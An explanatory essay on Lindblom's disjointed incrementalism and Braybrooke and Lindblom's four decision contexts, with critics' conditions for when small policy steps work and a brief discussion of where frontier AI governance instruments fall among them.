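# Decision contexts by degree of understanding and scale of change, and where frontier AI governance falls among them

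## Muddling through and why the kind of decision matters

Incrementalism is an approach to public policy in which decision makers change existing arrangements in small steps and use the results of each step to correct the next. Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, gave it its best-known defence in 1959. In their 1963 book *A Strategy of Decision*, he and the philosopher David Braybrooke argued that the approach suits only one of four kinds of decision. This raises the questions of when it is sensible to govern by small steps and corrections, and whether frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) is currently such a case.

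Writing on AI policy already gives conflicting advice, sometimes within a page. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), which treats AI governance as a problem of complex systems, recommends that governments treat their AI policies as provisional and include ways to revise and roll them back from the outset. It also warns that early interventions can lock systems into paths that later regulation struggles to correct. Each piece of advice is reasonable alone, but the two are hard to follow together because a government can roll back only those steps that have not locked anything in, and it would have to know in advance which steps those are.

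### Synoptic analysis and the objection to it

Synoptic analysis is the ideal of ranking all values, listing all options and tracing all consequences before choosing. Lindblom (1959) called it the "root" method in *The science of "muddling" through*, a *Public Administration Review* article that opens with an administrator who has to make policy on inflation.

To do the job synoptically, the administrator would first rank every value that inflation affects, including full employment, reasonable business profit, the protection of small savings, and the prevention of a stock market crash. The administrator would also need to know how much of one value is worth how much of another, such as how many jobs offset a given loss to small savers, which would take an enormous inquiry into what the members of a society want. The next step would be to list every possible policy, from strict central control,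 with prices and markets abolished, to a free market with no public controls. The administrator would then use economic theory to compare all the policies and pick the one that attains the most value.

Lindblom's other administrator just tries to keep prices level. A few other goals, such as full employment, may qualify that aim, but the administrator sets aside most other social values for the moment and does not rank the ones that remain. The administrator considers only the few options that come to mind, most of them familiar from earlier disputes, and judges them by the results of similar small steps in the past. The administrator relies little on theory and expects to return to the same problem soon. Lindblom called this the "branch" method because it builds out from the current situation, while the root method starts again from the fundamentals.

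Two years later, in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, Lindblom (1961) used the US federal budget to explain more fully why he preferred the second administrator, who looks like a careless version of the first. Part of his argument concerns capacity. The budget document ran to 2,000 pages and the committee hearings to many thousands more, and Lindblom doubted that any person or committee could make the thousands of comparisons that a real overview of $70 billion in spending requires. Dividing the work among subcommittees helps only so far, because somebody still has to coordinate the parts, some problems can't be divided, subordinates misreport to their superiors, and every subcommittee acquires goals of its own. Lindblom thought some problems lie so far beyond human intellect and information that flipping a coin would be more rational than attempting a reasoned solution.

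Synoptic analysis also needs an agreed ranking of values, and people do not agree on one. Majority rule does not supply it either. Voting for a candidate does not mean endorsing the candidate's foreign policy, most budget choices never come up in a campaign, and citizens differ over how far a bare majority should give way to a minority that cares more. Even the distinction between ends and means is unreliable, because one legislator may want a tax cut for its own sake while another sees it as one possible way to reach full employment.

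Lindblom thought it made sense for officials to get as close as they could to the ideal only if no other method existed. His argument rested more on familiar facts about Congress than on studies, and he said he would like to see research document it. Much of that research has since been done. Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, an anniversary essay for *Public Administration Review*, finds that the evidence on the limits of individual cognition, and on how conflicting preferences affect policy making, has grown stronger since 1959.

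Igor Ansoff, an early theorist of business strategy, reprinted the 1959 article in a Penguin collection but, as the economist John Kay recounts, thought Lindblom was wrong to call the root method unusable for complex policy. No government has ever ranked all values, but people did recommend that governments try, so Lindblom was not attacking a straw man. Atkinson (2011), in *Lindblom's lament*, describes the puzzle behind the theory as why decision makers routinely fail to decide holistically when so many people urge them to. The 1961 chapter quotes such recommendations from a standard work on budgeting, including that no final spending decision should be made before Congress can consider all claims on the budget together.

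Lindblom did not claim that the synoptic ideal is useless everywhere. The 1961 chapter quotes Charles Hitch, an economist at the RAND Corporation, on operations research, the mathematical modelling of practical decisions. Hitch wrote that a simple model can capture most of what matters for traffic control on the George Washington Bridge, but that the share of reality it captures in a major foreign-policy decision is "almost trivial". He thought that with each higher level of decision, the difficulties grew and the analysts' competence shrank by about an order of magnitude. If Hitch was right, which method is better depends on the decision. Braybrooke and Lindblom develop this idea systematically by sorting decisions into four contexts, based on degree of understanding and scale of change.

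### Disjointed incrementalism

Braybrooke and Lindblom named their alternative disjointed incrementalism. It is a strategy of comparing a few options close to present policy, trying one, and correcting it by results, with the analysis spread over many participants. Lindblom returned to it in "Still Muddling, Not Yet Through", his 1979 article for *Public Administration Review*, and restated its features:

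- Analysts look at only a few options, all of them fairly familiar.
- They consider values and facts together.
- They attend more to ills that need a remedy than to positive goals.
- Policy moves by trial, error and revised trial.
- Analysts explore some of the important consequences of an option and ignore others.
- Many participants, most of them partisans of some interest, divide the analytical work among themselves.

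"Incremental" means that the options differ only slightly from present policy. "Disjointed" means that the analysis is scattered among people who follow no common plan.

Lindblom defended considering values and facts together on the grounds that everybody shops this way. People buying a car compare models without first deciding how much speed they would give up for status, and some of what they value, such as a car's looks, occurs to them only once they see the cars. Similarly, few policy analysts can say in the abstract how they would trade inflation against unemployment, but most can choose between two programmes that offer slightly different amounts of each. Choosing this way also makes agreement easier. Lindblom pointed out that members of a group can agree on a sales tax for different reasons. Under the branch method, such agreement is the test of a good policy, whereas under the root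 method, a policy must be shown to be the best means to an agreed end.

Focusing on ills to remedy rather than goals to pursue works in a similar way. Legislators who could never agree on the ideal economy may well agree that too many people are out of work.

Most people now associate muddling through with trial and revised trial. Each choice is one in a series, so policymakers can use what they learn from a mistake in the next choice. *"Muddling Through"?*, a set of University of Utah course notes on the 1959 article, recommends building measures of success and fixed review points into a programme, and preferring steps that leave more options open for later, when people understand the situation better. This is more deliberate than anything Lindblom's inflation administrator does, and closer to what people usually mean today by adaptive regulation.

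Ignoring important consequences is the hardest feature to defend, and Lindblom knew that it looked shocking. His defence depends entirely on the last item in the list. He imagined a President who proposes a large highway programme to improve national defence, reduce congestion and promote economic development. The President's advisers ignore road deaths, the profits of existing toll roads and the homes that would be demolished, among other things. When the programme reaches Congress, representatives of the toll roads and of the states raise some of these neglected consequences and bargain for changes. Other interest groups later lobby the officials who carry out the programme. Years afterwards, churchmen notice that too many people are out driving on Sundays and look for a remedy, perhaps without connecting the problem to the highways. Each participant considers only some of the consequences,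 but the process as a whole may have dealt with most of the important ones.

Lindblom called this partisan mutual adjustment. Each decision-maker adapts to the positions the others have taken until none needs to adjust further, much as buyers and sellers in a market arrive at prices without a planner. Pal (2011), in *Assessing incrementalism*, recalls the 1959 version of the claim, in which every important value or interest has a watchdog.

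That is a strong assumption, and the highway story shows where it could fail. Some interests have no organised defender, and others have one who acts late. Lindblom allowed that a neglected value may move no one to action for a decade, until the danger to it becomes plain. A decade's delay is bearable for church attendance, but it would be much less so for a harm that nobody can undo after ten years. Later critics, Yehezkel Dror among the first, asked under what conditions the strategy deserves trust.

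Similar ideas appeared in other fields at about the same time. In RAND's *Economic development, research and development, policy making*, Albert Hirschman and Lindblom compared Hirschman's work on developing economies, Burton Klein and William Meckling's on technological research, and Lindblom's on policy. They found that the three lines of work had converged, though they had begun independently.

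By Bendor's count, the 1959 article had appeared in more than 40 anthologies and had 8,431 citations by March 2014, yet disjointed incrementalism had almost disappeared as a coherent strategy. Its parts are still used separately. Computer scientists and operations researchers routinely search near an existing solution, adapt it over many rounds and pool the work of many minds, and they often combine these habits with optimisation, which belongs to the synoptic side. But Lindblom's justification for the strategy does not always hold when only some of its parts are adopted. An agency that adopts trial and revision but keeps all the analysis in one office has given up the watchdogs, which were his reason for allowing it to ignore consequences.

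### Small steps and incremental thinking

"Incrementalism" has two meanings in this literature, and in 1979 Lindblom apologised for his part in the confusion. Incremental politics is political change by small steps, regardless of the analysis behind it. Incremental analysis is a way of thinking about a choice. Its simplest form compares only options that differ slightly from present policy, and disjointed incrementalism adds further features.

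Small changes and limited analysis do not always go together. A finance ministry could study every tax option it can think of and then move one rate by half a point. A government at war can reorganise an economy in months, largely on guesswork. A legislature may pass only small bills because many of its members can block large ones, in which case the size of the bills is evidence of vetoes but not of whether anyone is learning from results. Small steps need not be slow either. Lindblom argued in 1979 that a quick run of small changes can transform the status quo sooner than an occasional large reform.

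### Frontier AI governance

Frontier AI governance means the laws, company rules, standards and international agreements that steer the development and use of frontier AI. (The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* uses a broader definition that includes norms, institutions and the study of them.) *Toward a Federal Framework*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, covers the main instruments of frontier AI governance as of mid-2026. They include US state laws such as California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act; the EU's AI Act and its voluntary Code of Practice; the safety commitments that 20 companies signed at Seoul in 2024; the companies' own safety frameworks; and agreements under which US federal evaluators test models before release. Many of the laws identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them.

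California's record shows why it helps to distinguish incremental politics from incremental analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047 in September 2024, after heavy objections from industry, and a year later signed S.B. 53, which requires much less of developers. This move to a smaller step was incremental politics. Between the two decisions, Newsom commissioned an expert report on frontier AI policy, which provided some analysis, but the report could not draw on evidence of how a California frontier AI law had performed because the state did not have one yet.

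These instruments also contain very different kinds of decisions, and a method that suits one may not suit another. S.B. 53 generally gives a developer 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent, and the legislature can change those deadlines if they prove wrong. In June 2026 the federal government used export controls to block non-US citizens from two of Anthropic's most capable models, and it had little past experience from which to predict the effects.

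## The four decision contexts in Braybrooke and Lindblom

Lindblom never offered his strategy as a method for every decision. According to *Lindblom's lament*, he wrote in 1965 that a general endorsement of partisan mutual adjustment would be as misplaced as a general condemnation. He and Braybrooke had already used two properties in *A Strategy of Decision* to work out which decisions suit disjointed incrementalism. Understanding is how well decision makers can foresee the consequences of their options. Scale of change is how far the decision alters existing social conditions. Combining the two properties gives four decision contexts. Braybrooke and Lindblom matched each context with typical decisions and, where they knew of one, a method of analysis.

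| Understanding | Scale of change | Typical decisions | Method of analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Small | Some administrative and technical decisions | Synoptic analysis |
| Low | Small | Incremental politics | Disjointed incrementalism, among others |
| Low | Large | Wars, revolutions, crises and grand opportunities | None that is formalised or well understood |
| High | Large | Revolutionary and utopian decisions | None |

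Both usable methods belong to small changes. For large ones, where mistakes usually cost most, Braybrooke and Lindblom had nothing to recommend.

The last column is partly a description of what people do, rather than advice on what they should do. *A Strategy for Decision*, a RAND review of the book, praises it for explaining the rationale of decision-making as it occurs in the real world. A method that is common in some context isn't necessarily good, since people may use it because it takes little effort or because opponents block everything else.

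### Small changes with well-understood consequences

Synoptic analysis requires ranking values, listing the options and tracing the consequences of each. A bus company deciding how long to keep its buses can do all three. Suppose a bus costs $400,000 and has no resale value, and maintenance costs $10,000 in the first year, $20,000 in the second, and so on. The company cares only about average annual cost, so it has just one value to rank. If it keeps each bus for T years, it pays an average of 400,000 / T a year for the purchase and 5,000 × (T + 1) a year for maintenance. The total is $95,000 a year for eight years, about $94,400 for nine and $95,000 again for ten, so the company should replace its buses after nine years.

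Hitch's traffic problem on the George Washington Bridge belongs here too. But the table includes only "some" administrative and technical decisions, and adding a detail to the bus example shows why. If people living near the depot complain about fumes from the older buses, average cost no longer settles the matter, because somebody has to decide how many dollars a year cleaner air is worth. The decision is as small as before and the engineering is no harder, but the company no longer has an agreed value to maximise.

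### Small changes with poorly understood consequences

Disjointed incrementalism belongs to the context in which changes are small and understanding is low. When Britain introduced a national minimum wage in April 1999, economists disagreed about how many jobs it would destroy. The government set a cautious adult rate of £3.60 an hour, on the advice of a Low Pay Commission whose members came from employers, trade unions and universities. The rate rose to £3.70 in October 2000 and then, with little sign of lost jobs, to £4.10 a year later. The commission didn't have to predict what a wage of £6 would do to employment. It compared a few rates close to the existing one, observed the effects of each change and then recommended another. Its members' opposing interests gave them different reasons to look for problems.

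Public budgets are the standard example of incremental politics. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) describe a body of work in which annual budgets drift and seldom shift abruptly. Two conventions produce the drift. Each year's budget starts from the previous allocation, known as the base, and agencies share any increase roughly equally, which is their "fair share". If total spending grows by 4 per cent, each agency gets about 4 per cent more. A legislature could follow both conventions for decades without asking whether any programme works. It would be making small changes with poor understanding, and learning nothing from them. (The budget model is itself contested. Jones and Baumgartner report heavy criticism of it as a description of how governments choose, on theoretical, methodological and empirical grounds.)

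So small steps may not work even for a decision that falls in this context. Lustick's *Explaining the Variable Utility of Disjointed Incrementalism* (1980) sets out four conditions that make the strategy less useful, one of which is the presence of thresholds.

### Large changes with poorly understood consequences

In 2008 the US government first dealt with failing financial firms one at a time. It helped to rescue Bear Stearns in March and let Lehman Brothers fail in September. Credit markets then seized up, and in early October Congress authorised $700 billion, mainly so that the Treasury could buy troubled mortgage assets. Within two weeks the Treasury had decided to put $250 billion into banks as capital instead, and in November it announced that it would not buy the assets.

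Officials used trial and error, but within a commitment that was enormous from the start. They could not test a $700 billion rescue by trying a $7 billion one, because a small rescue would not have reassured anybody. Grand opportunities put governments in a similar position. East Germany adopted the West German mark on 1 July 1990, with wages converted at one to one, while leaders in Bonn worried that the chance of unification might pass. Economists warned that the conversion rate would harm East German firms, but no earlier case was similar enough to settle the argument.

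Why would people who understand little take such big steps? Lindblom's reasoning suggests that they should do the opposite, since ignorance is his main argument for caution. *Assessing incrementalism* disputes the link. In Lindblom's account, caution comes largely from many competing interests that hold one another back, and limited knowledge alone need not produce it. The article lists circumstances in which ignorant leaders may well act boldly:

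- They also want something besides a good policy, such as popularity or a reputation for decisiveness.
- They see the trouble as systemic, so that the problem is the banking system and no longer a single bank.
- Their assessment of risk is complicated. Even a risk-averse leader may gamble when political survival is at stake.
- Few institutions constrain them, or they can find a way around the ones that do.

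The article argues that under these conditions, large and risky decisions are as likely as incremental ones. It offers President Obama's first 100 days as a possible model and suggests that such decisions may have become more common over the previous fifty years. It calls the list a thought experiment and has no count of decisions to support the suggestion. Still, the 2008 rescue fits well. If the article is right, governments fairly often face a kind of decision for which Braybrooke and Lindblom provided no method.

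### Large changes with well-understood consequences

Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolshevik government nationalised industry, requisitioned grain and moved towards distributing goods without money. Many of its economists believed they could predict the results from their theory of society. Production collapsed, and in 1921 the government brought back private trade. Historians still argue over how much of the episode was doctrine and how much was improvisation in a civil war, but the phrase "revolutionary and utopian" brings to mind whatever part of it was doctrine.

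The Bolshevik example also shows why this context is odd, because the Bolsheviks thought they understood the consequences and did not. An observer who goes by what they believed would call this a well-understood large change, while one who goes by what they actually knew would put it with wars and crises. The table gives no method for well-understood large changes, presumably because Lindblom doubted that anyone could carry out synoptic analysis, which seems the natural method, for even a single year's federal budget, let alone for a new society.

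There are real cases, though, among changes smaller than a revolution. On 3 September 1967, Sweden moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right. The switch had to happen all at once, but planners had a good idea of what driving on the right would be like because Norway, Denmark and Finland already did it. They spent years preparing the signs, junctions, buses and public information.

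One could object that this was not a large change in the relevant sense. It affected everyone on the roads, but the following week they drove to the same jobs in the same cars. Whether Sweden's decision belongs with the bus company's or the revolutionaries' depends on what "large" means, which the table does little to clarify.

### What counts as a small change

Lindblom took up this problem in his 1979 article, using examples from monetary policy. Raising or lowering the discount rate, the rate at which a central bank lends to other banks, is extremely incremental. Deciding for the first time to use the discount rate as a means of control is less so. Creating the Federal Reserve System was a bigger step, though he still counted it as incremental. Abolishing money, which both the Soviet and the Cuban revolutionaries tried, is not incremental.

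Lindblom thought it mattered little where one draws the line between small and large changes, provided everyone remembers that size is a continuum. He may be right about describing policy, but the line matters a good deal when choosing a method, because the table gives disjointed incrementalism as the method for small changes made with limited understanding and gives no method for large ones. Few people in 1913 would have called the creation of the Federal Reserve a small change.

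Measuring change in percentages does not solve the problem either. An agency's budget that grows by 7 per cent a year doubles in about ten years, though each yearly decision looks small. M. A. H. Dempster and Aaron Wildavsky, who had worked on budgeting theory since the 1960s, concluded in a 1979 article, *On Change: Or, There Is No Magic Size for an Increment*, that no particular size makes a change incremental. They proposed to look at the regularity of change instead. If the people who make a budget keep dealing with one another by the same rules, the process is incremental even when the sums change a lot. By this test, a programme that grows by 15 per cent every year under a fixed formula is incremental, but a 3 per cent rise after the formula is scrapped is not.

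Regularity is a good test for decisions that recur every year, but it can't be applied to Sweden's switch, which happened once. It also doesn't measure what Braybrooke and Lindblom meant, because a stable rule can change a society greatly over time.

### How the two axes depend on each other

The table treats understanding and scale as separate properties, but Lindblom had not always done so. In *Politics, Economics, and Welfare* (1953), he and the political scientist Robert Dahl defined incrementalism as comparing existing reality with closely related alternatives. *Assessing incrementalism* quotes the definition as including small adjustments, and also larger ones if people know about as much about their consequences as about those of present conditions. Sweden's switch would therefore be incremental, however many people it affected. Under this definition, a step is small if it does not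 take decision makers beyond what they know, so scale depends partly on understanding.

Braybrooke and Lindblom's later scheme is clearer on this point, because it at least treats size and knowledge separately. Yet the two remain linked in practice. Dahl and Lindblom listed easier prediction among the advantages of incrementalism, since an option close to present policy has consequences close to those people already see. So the "low" understanding of incremental politics can't be as low as that of wars and crises. The members of the Low Pay Commission did not know how a minimum wage of £3.70 would affect employment, but they had watched the effects of £3.60 for some time and knew far more about the likely results than the Treasury knew about those of a $700 billion rescue. A table with only two values for understanding hides this difference, which is much of the reason for preferring small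 steps.

A bigger problem is that scale depends on how far a decision alters social conditions, and with poor understanding nobody can be sure of that beforehand. In September 2008, letting Lehman Brothers fail might have looked like a limited decision. The government had treated Bear Stearns as a single case six months earlier, and not intervening seems smaller than a rescue. It turned out to be one of the most consequential choices of the crisis. A decision maker using the table therefore needs to know that a change is small before choosing the method suited to poor understanding. Sometimes this is easy. A decision maker can be confident that a 10 pence rise in the minimum wage will not bring down an economy, even without being able to predict its effect on jobs. This confidence requires some assurance about how bad the effects could get, but not a forecast of them.

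Understanding is also hard to observe. Dahl and Lindblom wrote in 1953 that a successful policy maker works with good theory that is mostly unconscious, drawn from intuition and scattered experience, while a theorist who fails at policy making has bad theory, partly from trying to keep it explicit and orderly. If so, an experienced official may understand a decision well but be unable to write down their reasoning. Lindblom's 1959 article similarly says that practitioners know the chain of earlier steps behind a policy in a way that outside theorists do not. *Assessing incrementalism* accepts much of this but adds that some of the worst large decisions came from people who relied on their instincts or experience. A long report or a confident official is therefore poor evidence that a decision belongs in the well-understood half of the table. A record of accurate predictions would be better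 evidence, but no such record exists for new kinds of decision.

### Agreement on goals: Hayes's typology

The axes also leave out conflict, as the example of the depot with the fumes suggests. Understanding covers a policy's consequences, but people can foresee those perfectly well and still fight over the policy.

Parliament's long argument over Sunday shopping in England was of this kind. Shops in Scotland could already open on Sundays, so the effects of allowing it in England were fairly predictable. In 1986 the Commons still defeated a bill to allow it. Trade unions and churches had objections that no forecast could have resolved. In 1994 Parliament settled on a compromise that lets large shops open for six hours on Sundays. Braybrooke and Lindblom's table would make such a modest, predictable change a case for synoptic analysis, but Parliament resolved it by bargaining.

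Michael Hayes, in *Incrementalism and Public Policy*, also considers goals. The book develops two typologies of the circumstances in which major policy change occurs, and it studies the federal strip-mining act of 1977 and Presidents Nixon and Carter's failed attempts to enact comprehensive welfare reform. One typology sorts decisions by whether people agree on goals and whether they have adequate knowledge. Hayes's encyclopedia article *Incrementalism and Public Policy-Making* describes the two clear cases. Where people disagree about objectives and know too little, policy changes through bargaining over proposals close to the status quo, and any large change comes from many small ones. Where long experience has produced both consensus on values and adequate knowledge, a "rationalizing breakthrough", a major departure that people have good reason to expect to work, becomes possible.

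Sunday shopping falls between these, because people had the relevant knowledge but did not agree. With childhood leukaemia in the 1950s, everyone wanted fewer children to die, but hardly anyone knew how to achieve it. Braybrooke and Lindblom's axis separates these two cases by how much people knew, but not by whether they agreed. This matters because more research could help the doctors but would have done little to settle the disagreement in Parliament.

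Hayes's breakthrough also belongs in the context where Braybrooke and Lindblom found no method. Congress deregulated US airlines in 1978, after forty years of federal control over fares and routes. It could look at California and Texas, where airlines that flew only within the state were free of federal control and charged less. Liberals and conservatives both came to support the change. This was a large change made with good understanding, which came from decades of regulation and the natural experiment in those states. Small and large changes are therefore less opposed than the table suggests, since a long series of small changes can provide the understanding needed for a large one. However, this method is slow and does not work for a problem without a history.

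*Incrementalism and Public Policy-Making* notes that ambitious policy changes often become incremental when they are administered, as public attention and support for strong action wane. A statute that looks revolutionary when signed can change rather little in practice, which is another reason to be careful with the scale axis.

The two typologies also treat scale differently. Braybrooke and Lindblom take the size of a change as given and ask which method suits it, while Hayes treats size as an outcome that agreement and knowledge help to explain. Political institutions also affect the size of a change. *Lindblom's lament* describes the work of George Tsebelis, a political scientist who counts "veto players", the people or bodies whose consent a change requires. In his theory, countries with many veto players whose views lie far apart can pass only incremental legislation, however much their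 officials know. A third scheme, by Michael Howlett and M. Ramesh, seems to contradict Braybrooke and Lindblom directly. It holds that incrementalism suits a relatively simple policy context with tight constraints on decision makers, whereas Lindblom recommended small steps because problems are complex. The conflict may lie partly in what they mean by complexity. As *Lindblom's lament* presents them, Howlett and Ramesh are concerned with cases where many actors take part and mutual adjustment cannot be relied on to coordinate them, which is a different difficulty from not knowing what a policy will do.

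### Change that no decision brings about

Scale of change refers to how much change a decision itself causes, which can differ greatly from how fast the world is changing for other reasons.

In 1896 the British Parliament passed a modest amendment relaxing the rules for light motor vehicles. It raised their speed limit from 4 miles an hour on country roads to a maximum of 14, and dropped the requirement that somebody walk ahead of them. Over the next seventy years cars greatly changed British towns, work and shopping, but no Parliament ever voted on whether most households should own one. The law permitted a large change that came mainly from engineers, manufacturers and buyers. If there had been no restrictive rules, Parliament could have permitted the same change by doing nothing.

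*Lindblom's lament* points out that Lindblom wrote very little about inaction. Incrementalism assumes at least some change in policy, but the pull of the status quo can be strong enough to prevent any. A government that leaves its rules alone may still be accepting a very large change, which one would miss by looking only at the size of the government's own step.

The northern cod fishery off Newfoundland is a harsher example. Canada's government set a catch limit each year. In the late 1980s it cut the limit by about 12 per cent, from about 266,000 tonnes to about 235,000, although scientists had advised a much deeper cut. Each quota was a small adjustment to the last, and the stock was collapsing faster than the quotas fell. *Lindblom's lament* cites the collapse as a case where it is hard to imagine an adequate measured, incremental response.

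Lindblom's claim that a quick run of small steps can outpace a large reform rests on a formula from his 1979 article:

speed of change = size of step × frequency of step

Suppose one government raises a tax by half a percentage point every quarter, and another raises it by 10 points once in ten years. The first government adds 2 points a year, which comes to 20 points over the decade, twice as much as the second. Lindblom expected frequent small steps to be more common than rare large ones, because small steps provoke less opposition than a drastic proposal and a government can therefore take more of them.

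The formula holds only if the steps go in the same direction. If 10 of the first government's 40 steps are reversals, the net change is (30 − 10) × 0.5 = 10 points, and the government loses its advantage. A government that corrects its mistakes can be expected to reverse some steps, so it will often move more slowly than the formula suggests. Frequent steps also have a drawback when effects come late. If a tax rise takes a year to show results, the quarterly government will have taken four steps before it learns what the first one did. The formula also gives only the speed of policy change. Canada could have cut its quotas every month and still lost the cod if the cuts had stayed too small for the rate at which the stock was falling.

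### Several contexts within one policy field

Braybrooke and Lindblom classified decisions, and a policy field usually contains decisions from several of their contexts. In Canadian fisheries policy, scheduling patrol boats to cover the most water on a given fuel budget is a technical decision with well-understood consequences, and an analyst with a computer can come close to the best answer. Setting the yearly quota was incremental politics, in which fishing companies, inshore fishers, scientists and ministers each argued for their own estimates of what the stock could bear. When Canada extended its control of fishing to 200 miles from the coast in 1977, it had a grand opportunity, and many people expected a long boom that did not come. In July 1992 the government closed the northern cod fishery for what it said would be two years, but it did not lift the closure until 2024.

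The same minister could have faced three of these decisions within a few years, and advice to "govern fisheries incrementally" would have been sound for some and useless for others. The quota decision also changed context over time. Setting an annual limit was a small adjustment while fish were plentiful, but by 1992 the only sensible limit was close to zero, and setting it put tens of thousands of people out of work.

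## When small steps work: the conditions set by Dror, Schulman and Lustick

Canada's cod quota met most of Lindblom's requirements. It was set every year, each limit stayed close to the one before, and people with opposed interests argued over it, but the stock still collapsed. Small steps evidently need more than a small, recurring decision to succeed, and from 1964 onwards several of Lindblom's readers tried to work out what else was needed. *Lindblom's lament* describes his critics as, with few exceptions, admirers who wanted to set limits around incrementalism rather than refute it.

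### Dror's three conditions

Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli scholar of public policy, published one of the earliest replies in *Public Administration Review* in 1964, under the title "Muddling Through—'Science' or Inertia?". He argued that small changes to existing policy are adequate only if three conditions hold:

- Present policies are broadly satisfactory.
- The problems that policy has to deal with stay much the same.
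- The means available for dealing with them stay much the same.

Small steps work only when present policies are satisfactory, because a small step leads to a policy close to the present one. If the present policy and its close alternatives are all bad, comparing a few familiar options will produce a slightly better version of a bad policy. When Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, began to boycott the city's buses in December 1955, their leaders at first asked only for a milder form of segregation, in which Black passengers would sit from the back, white passengers would sit from the front, and nobody would have to give up a seat. The city refused even that. A year later, after a court ruling, segregation on the buses ended. An analyst comparing seating plans in 1955 would have been choosing among options that many passengers found intolerable. Whether present policies are satisfactory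 therefore depends on who has to be satisfied. *Lindblom's lament* expresses doubt that incremental strategies always suit the pressing problems of a society deeply divided between haves and have-nots.

Continuity of problems means that tomorrow's problems resemble today's enough for experience to carry over. Between the Second World War and 1973, American demand for electricity grew by about 7 per cent a year, and utilities learned to order power stations accordingly. After the oil crisis, growth fell to less than half that rate, and over the following years the utilities cancelled around a hundred nuclear reactors they had ordered or begun to build. They had ordered too much capacity without being especially careless, because their quarter of a century of good experience came from before the problem changed.

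The means of dealing with a problem can change while the problem stays the same. In 1940 doctors treated tuberculosis mainly with rest and fresh air in sanatoriums, and a health authority could usefully ask whether to add beds or lengthen stays. Streptomycin and the drug combinations that followed it made most sanatoriums unnecessary within about twenty years. Most patients could then take their medicine at home, so what officials had learned about the best length of stay was of little use.

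Dror's conditions are easier to check afterwards than beforehand. In 1972 an American utility could have argued, with good evidence, that its problem was continuous. *Assessing incrementalism* reports Dror's argument that innovative policy could not rely on incrementalism, even though many industrialised states stressed innovation. His later work treated decisions made in a crisis as a normal part of policy making. If that is right, the continuity condition fails fairly often.

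### Undertakings with a minimum size

Dror's conditions mostly concern the circumstances around a policy, but Paul Schulman, a political scientist at the University of Tennessee, looked at the policies themselves. In *Nonincremental Policy Making*, Schulman (1975) objected that his colleagues assumed all policy to be divisible, meaning that governments hand out benefits piecemeal, in proportion to each group's power or to the publicity its needs receive. A road budget is divisible because a legislature can give every district a few miles of road, and cutting the budget by a tenth means roughly a tenth less road. Schulman argued that some policies are indivisible, and his main case was manned space exploration.

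An undertaking of this kind fails below a minimum size. If Congress had given NASA only a third of the money it needed to reach the Moon, NASA would not have landed anyone there. President Kennedy proposed the landing in May 1961, when the United States had about 15 minutes of human spaceflight experience. By the mid-1960s NASA received about 4 per cent of federal spending, and some 400,000 people were working on the programme, most of them for contractors.

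Such a programme is also hard to shrink. Schulman's sources include Gallup polls from 1965 to 1969 and news reports from August and September 1969, weeks after the first Moon landing, about trouble and resignations by scientists at NASA. In 1970 NASA cancelled its last three planned landings. Schulman also cites work on the decay of cities and on "deviance-amplifying" processes, in which a small movement sets off further movement in the same direction. Lindblom's strategy relies on the opposite process, in which a departure that goes badly provokes a correction.

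Although Congress could not try out a small Moon programme, NASA could test the flight in small parts. It flew one astronaut at a time, then two, and used the two-man flights to practise bringing spacecraft together in orbit. After a fire on the launch pad killed three astronauts in January 1967, engineers redesigned the spacecraft before anyone flew in it. Apollo 8 circled the Moon without a lander in December 1968, and Apollo 10 took a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface the following May. Schulman's argument therefore applies to the decision to commit the money, and much less to the thousands of decisions that followed.

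### Lustick's four conditions

In 1980, Ian Lustick took a more general approach, arguing that the right response to complexity depends on what kind an organisation faces. Organisation theorists of the time recommended decentralisation, disjointed incrementalism and market-like coordination as rational responses to complex problems. Lustick set out four conditions that make disjointed incrementalism less useful relative to other approaches. He derived them from the logic of muddling through, which makes his criticism harder to dismiss than the complaint that small steps are timid. Lindblom defended the strategy largely because people can learn from one trial before making the next, so anything that prevents learning or another trial weakens that defence.

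*Lindblom's lament* discusses the article with emphasis on thresholds, decisions that cannot be split into manageable pieces, and budgets that rule out trial and error. *Assessing incrementalism* cites Lustick on who controls the decision.

A threshold is a point at which one more small step produces a disproportionate effect. Lustick argues that incrementalism works well when the variables that matter are continuous. Suppose two towns each allow factories to discharge waste into the town's own lake, and each raises its annual limit by 10 tonnes every year. In one lake the harm grows with the waste, while the other has a threshold at 65 tonnes.

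| Annual discharge | Fish lost, lake with gradual harm | Fish lost, lake with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tonnes | 2% | 0% |
| 30 tonnes | 6% | 0% |
| 60 tonnes | 12% | 0% |
| 70 tonnes | 14% | 90% |

Officials at the first lake can stop as soon as the losses exceed what they will accept, but those at the second get six good results in a row and then lose nearly all the fish.

How the officials should interpret the six good results depends on what they assume about the lake. If they assume that each step independently has the same unknown chance of causing harm, they can use Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for that case. It puts the chance of harm on the next step at 1 in 2 before any trials and 1 in 8 after six harmless ones. If they instead assume that there is a threshold somewhere between 0 and 100 tonnes, with every position equally likely, the first step has a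 1 in 10 chance of crossing it. After six harmless steps, the threshold must lie in the remaining 40 tonnes, so the next step has a 1 in 4 chance. The six good results therefore lower the estimated risk under the first assumption but raise it under the second, and the officials cannot tell from the record which assumption is right.

Reversing the steps may not help either. Shallow lakes that have turned murky often stay murky after pollution falls to a level at which they used to be clear.

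*Lindblom's lament* gives large weapons procurements as its example of decisions that cannot be divided into small steps. A navy has no use for half an aircraft carrier, and even reducing the number of carriers can be impractical. In 2010 a new British government looked for savings on two carriers that its predecessor had ordered, and concluded that under the contracts it would cost more to cancel the second ship than to build it.

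The difficulty lies more in buying a weapon than in designing it. The US Air Force paid for two rival prototypes and flew both in 1974 before choosing the one that became the F-16. A government can often divide the search for a weapon even when the weapon itself is indivisible, which is close to what Klein and Meckling had recommended for technological research.

A budget can rule out trial and error if it covers only one or two trials. If each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of working, an agency that can afford ten attempts has an 89 per cent chance of at least one success, while an agency that can afford two has a 36 per cent chance. The second agency may do better to spend its money studying the problem first.

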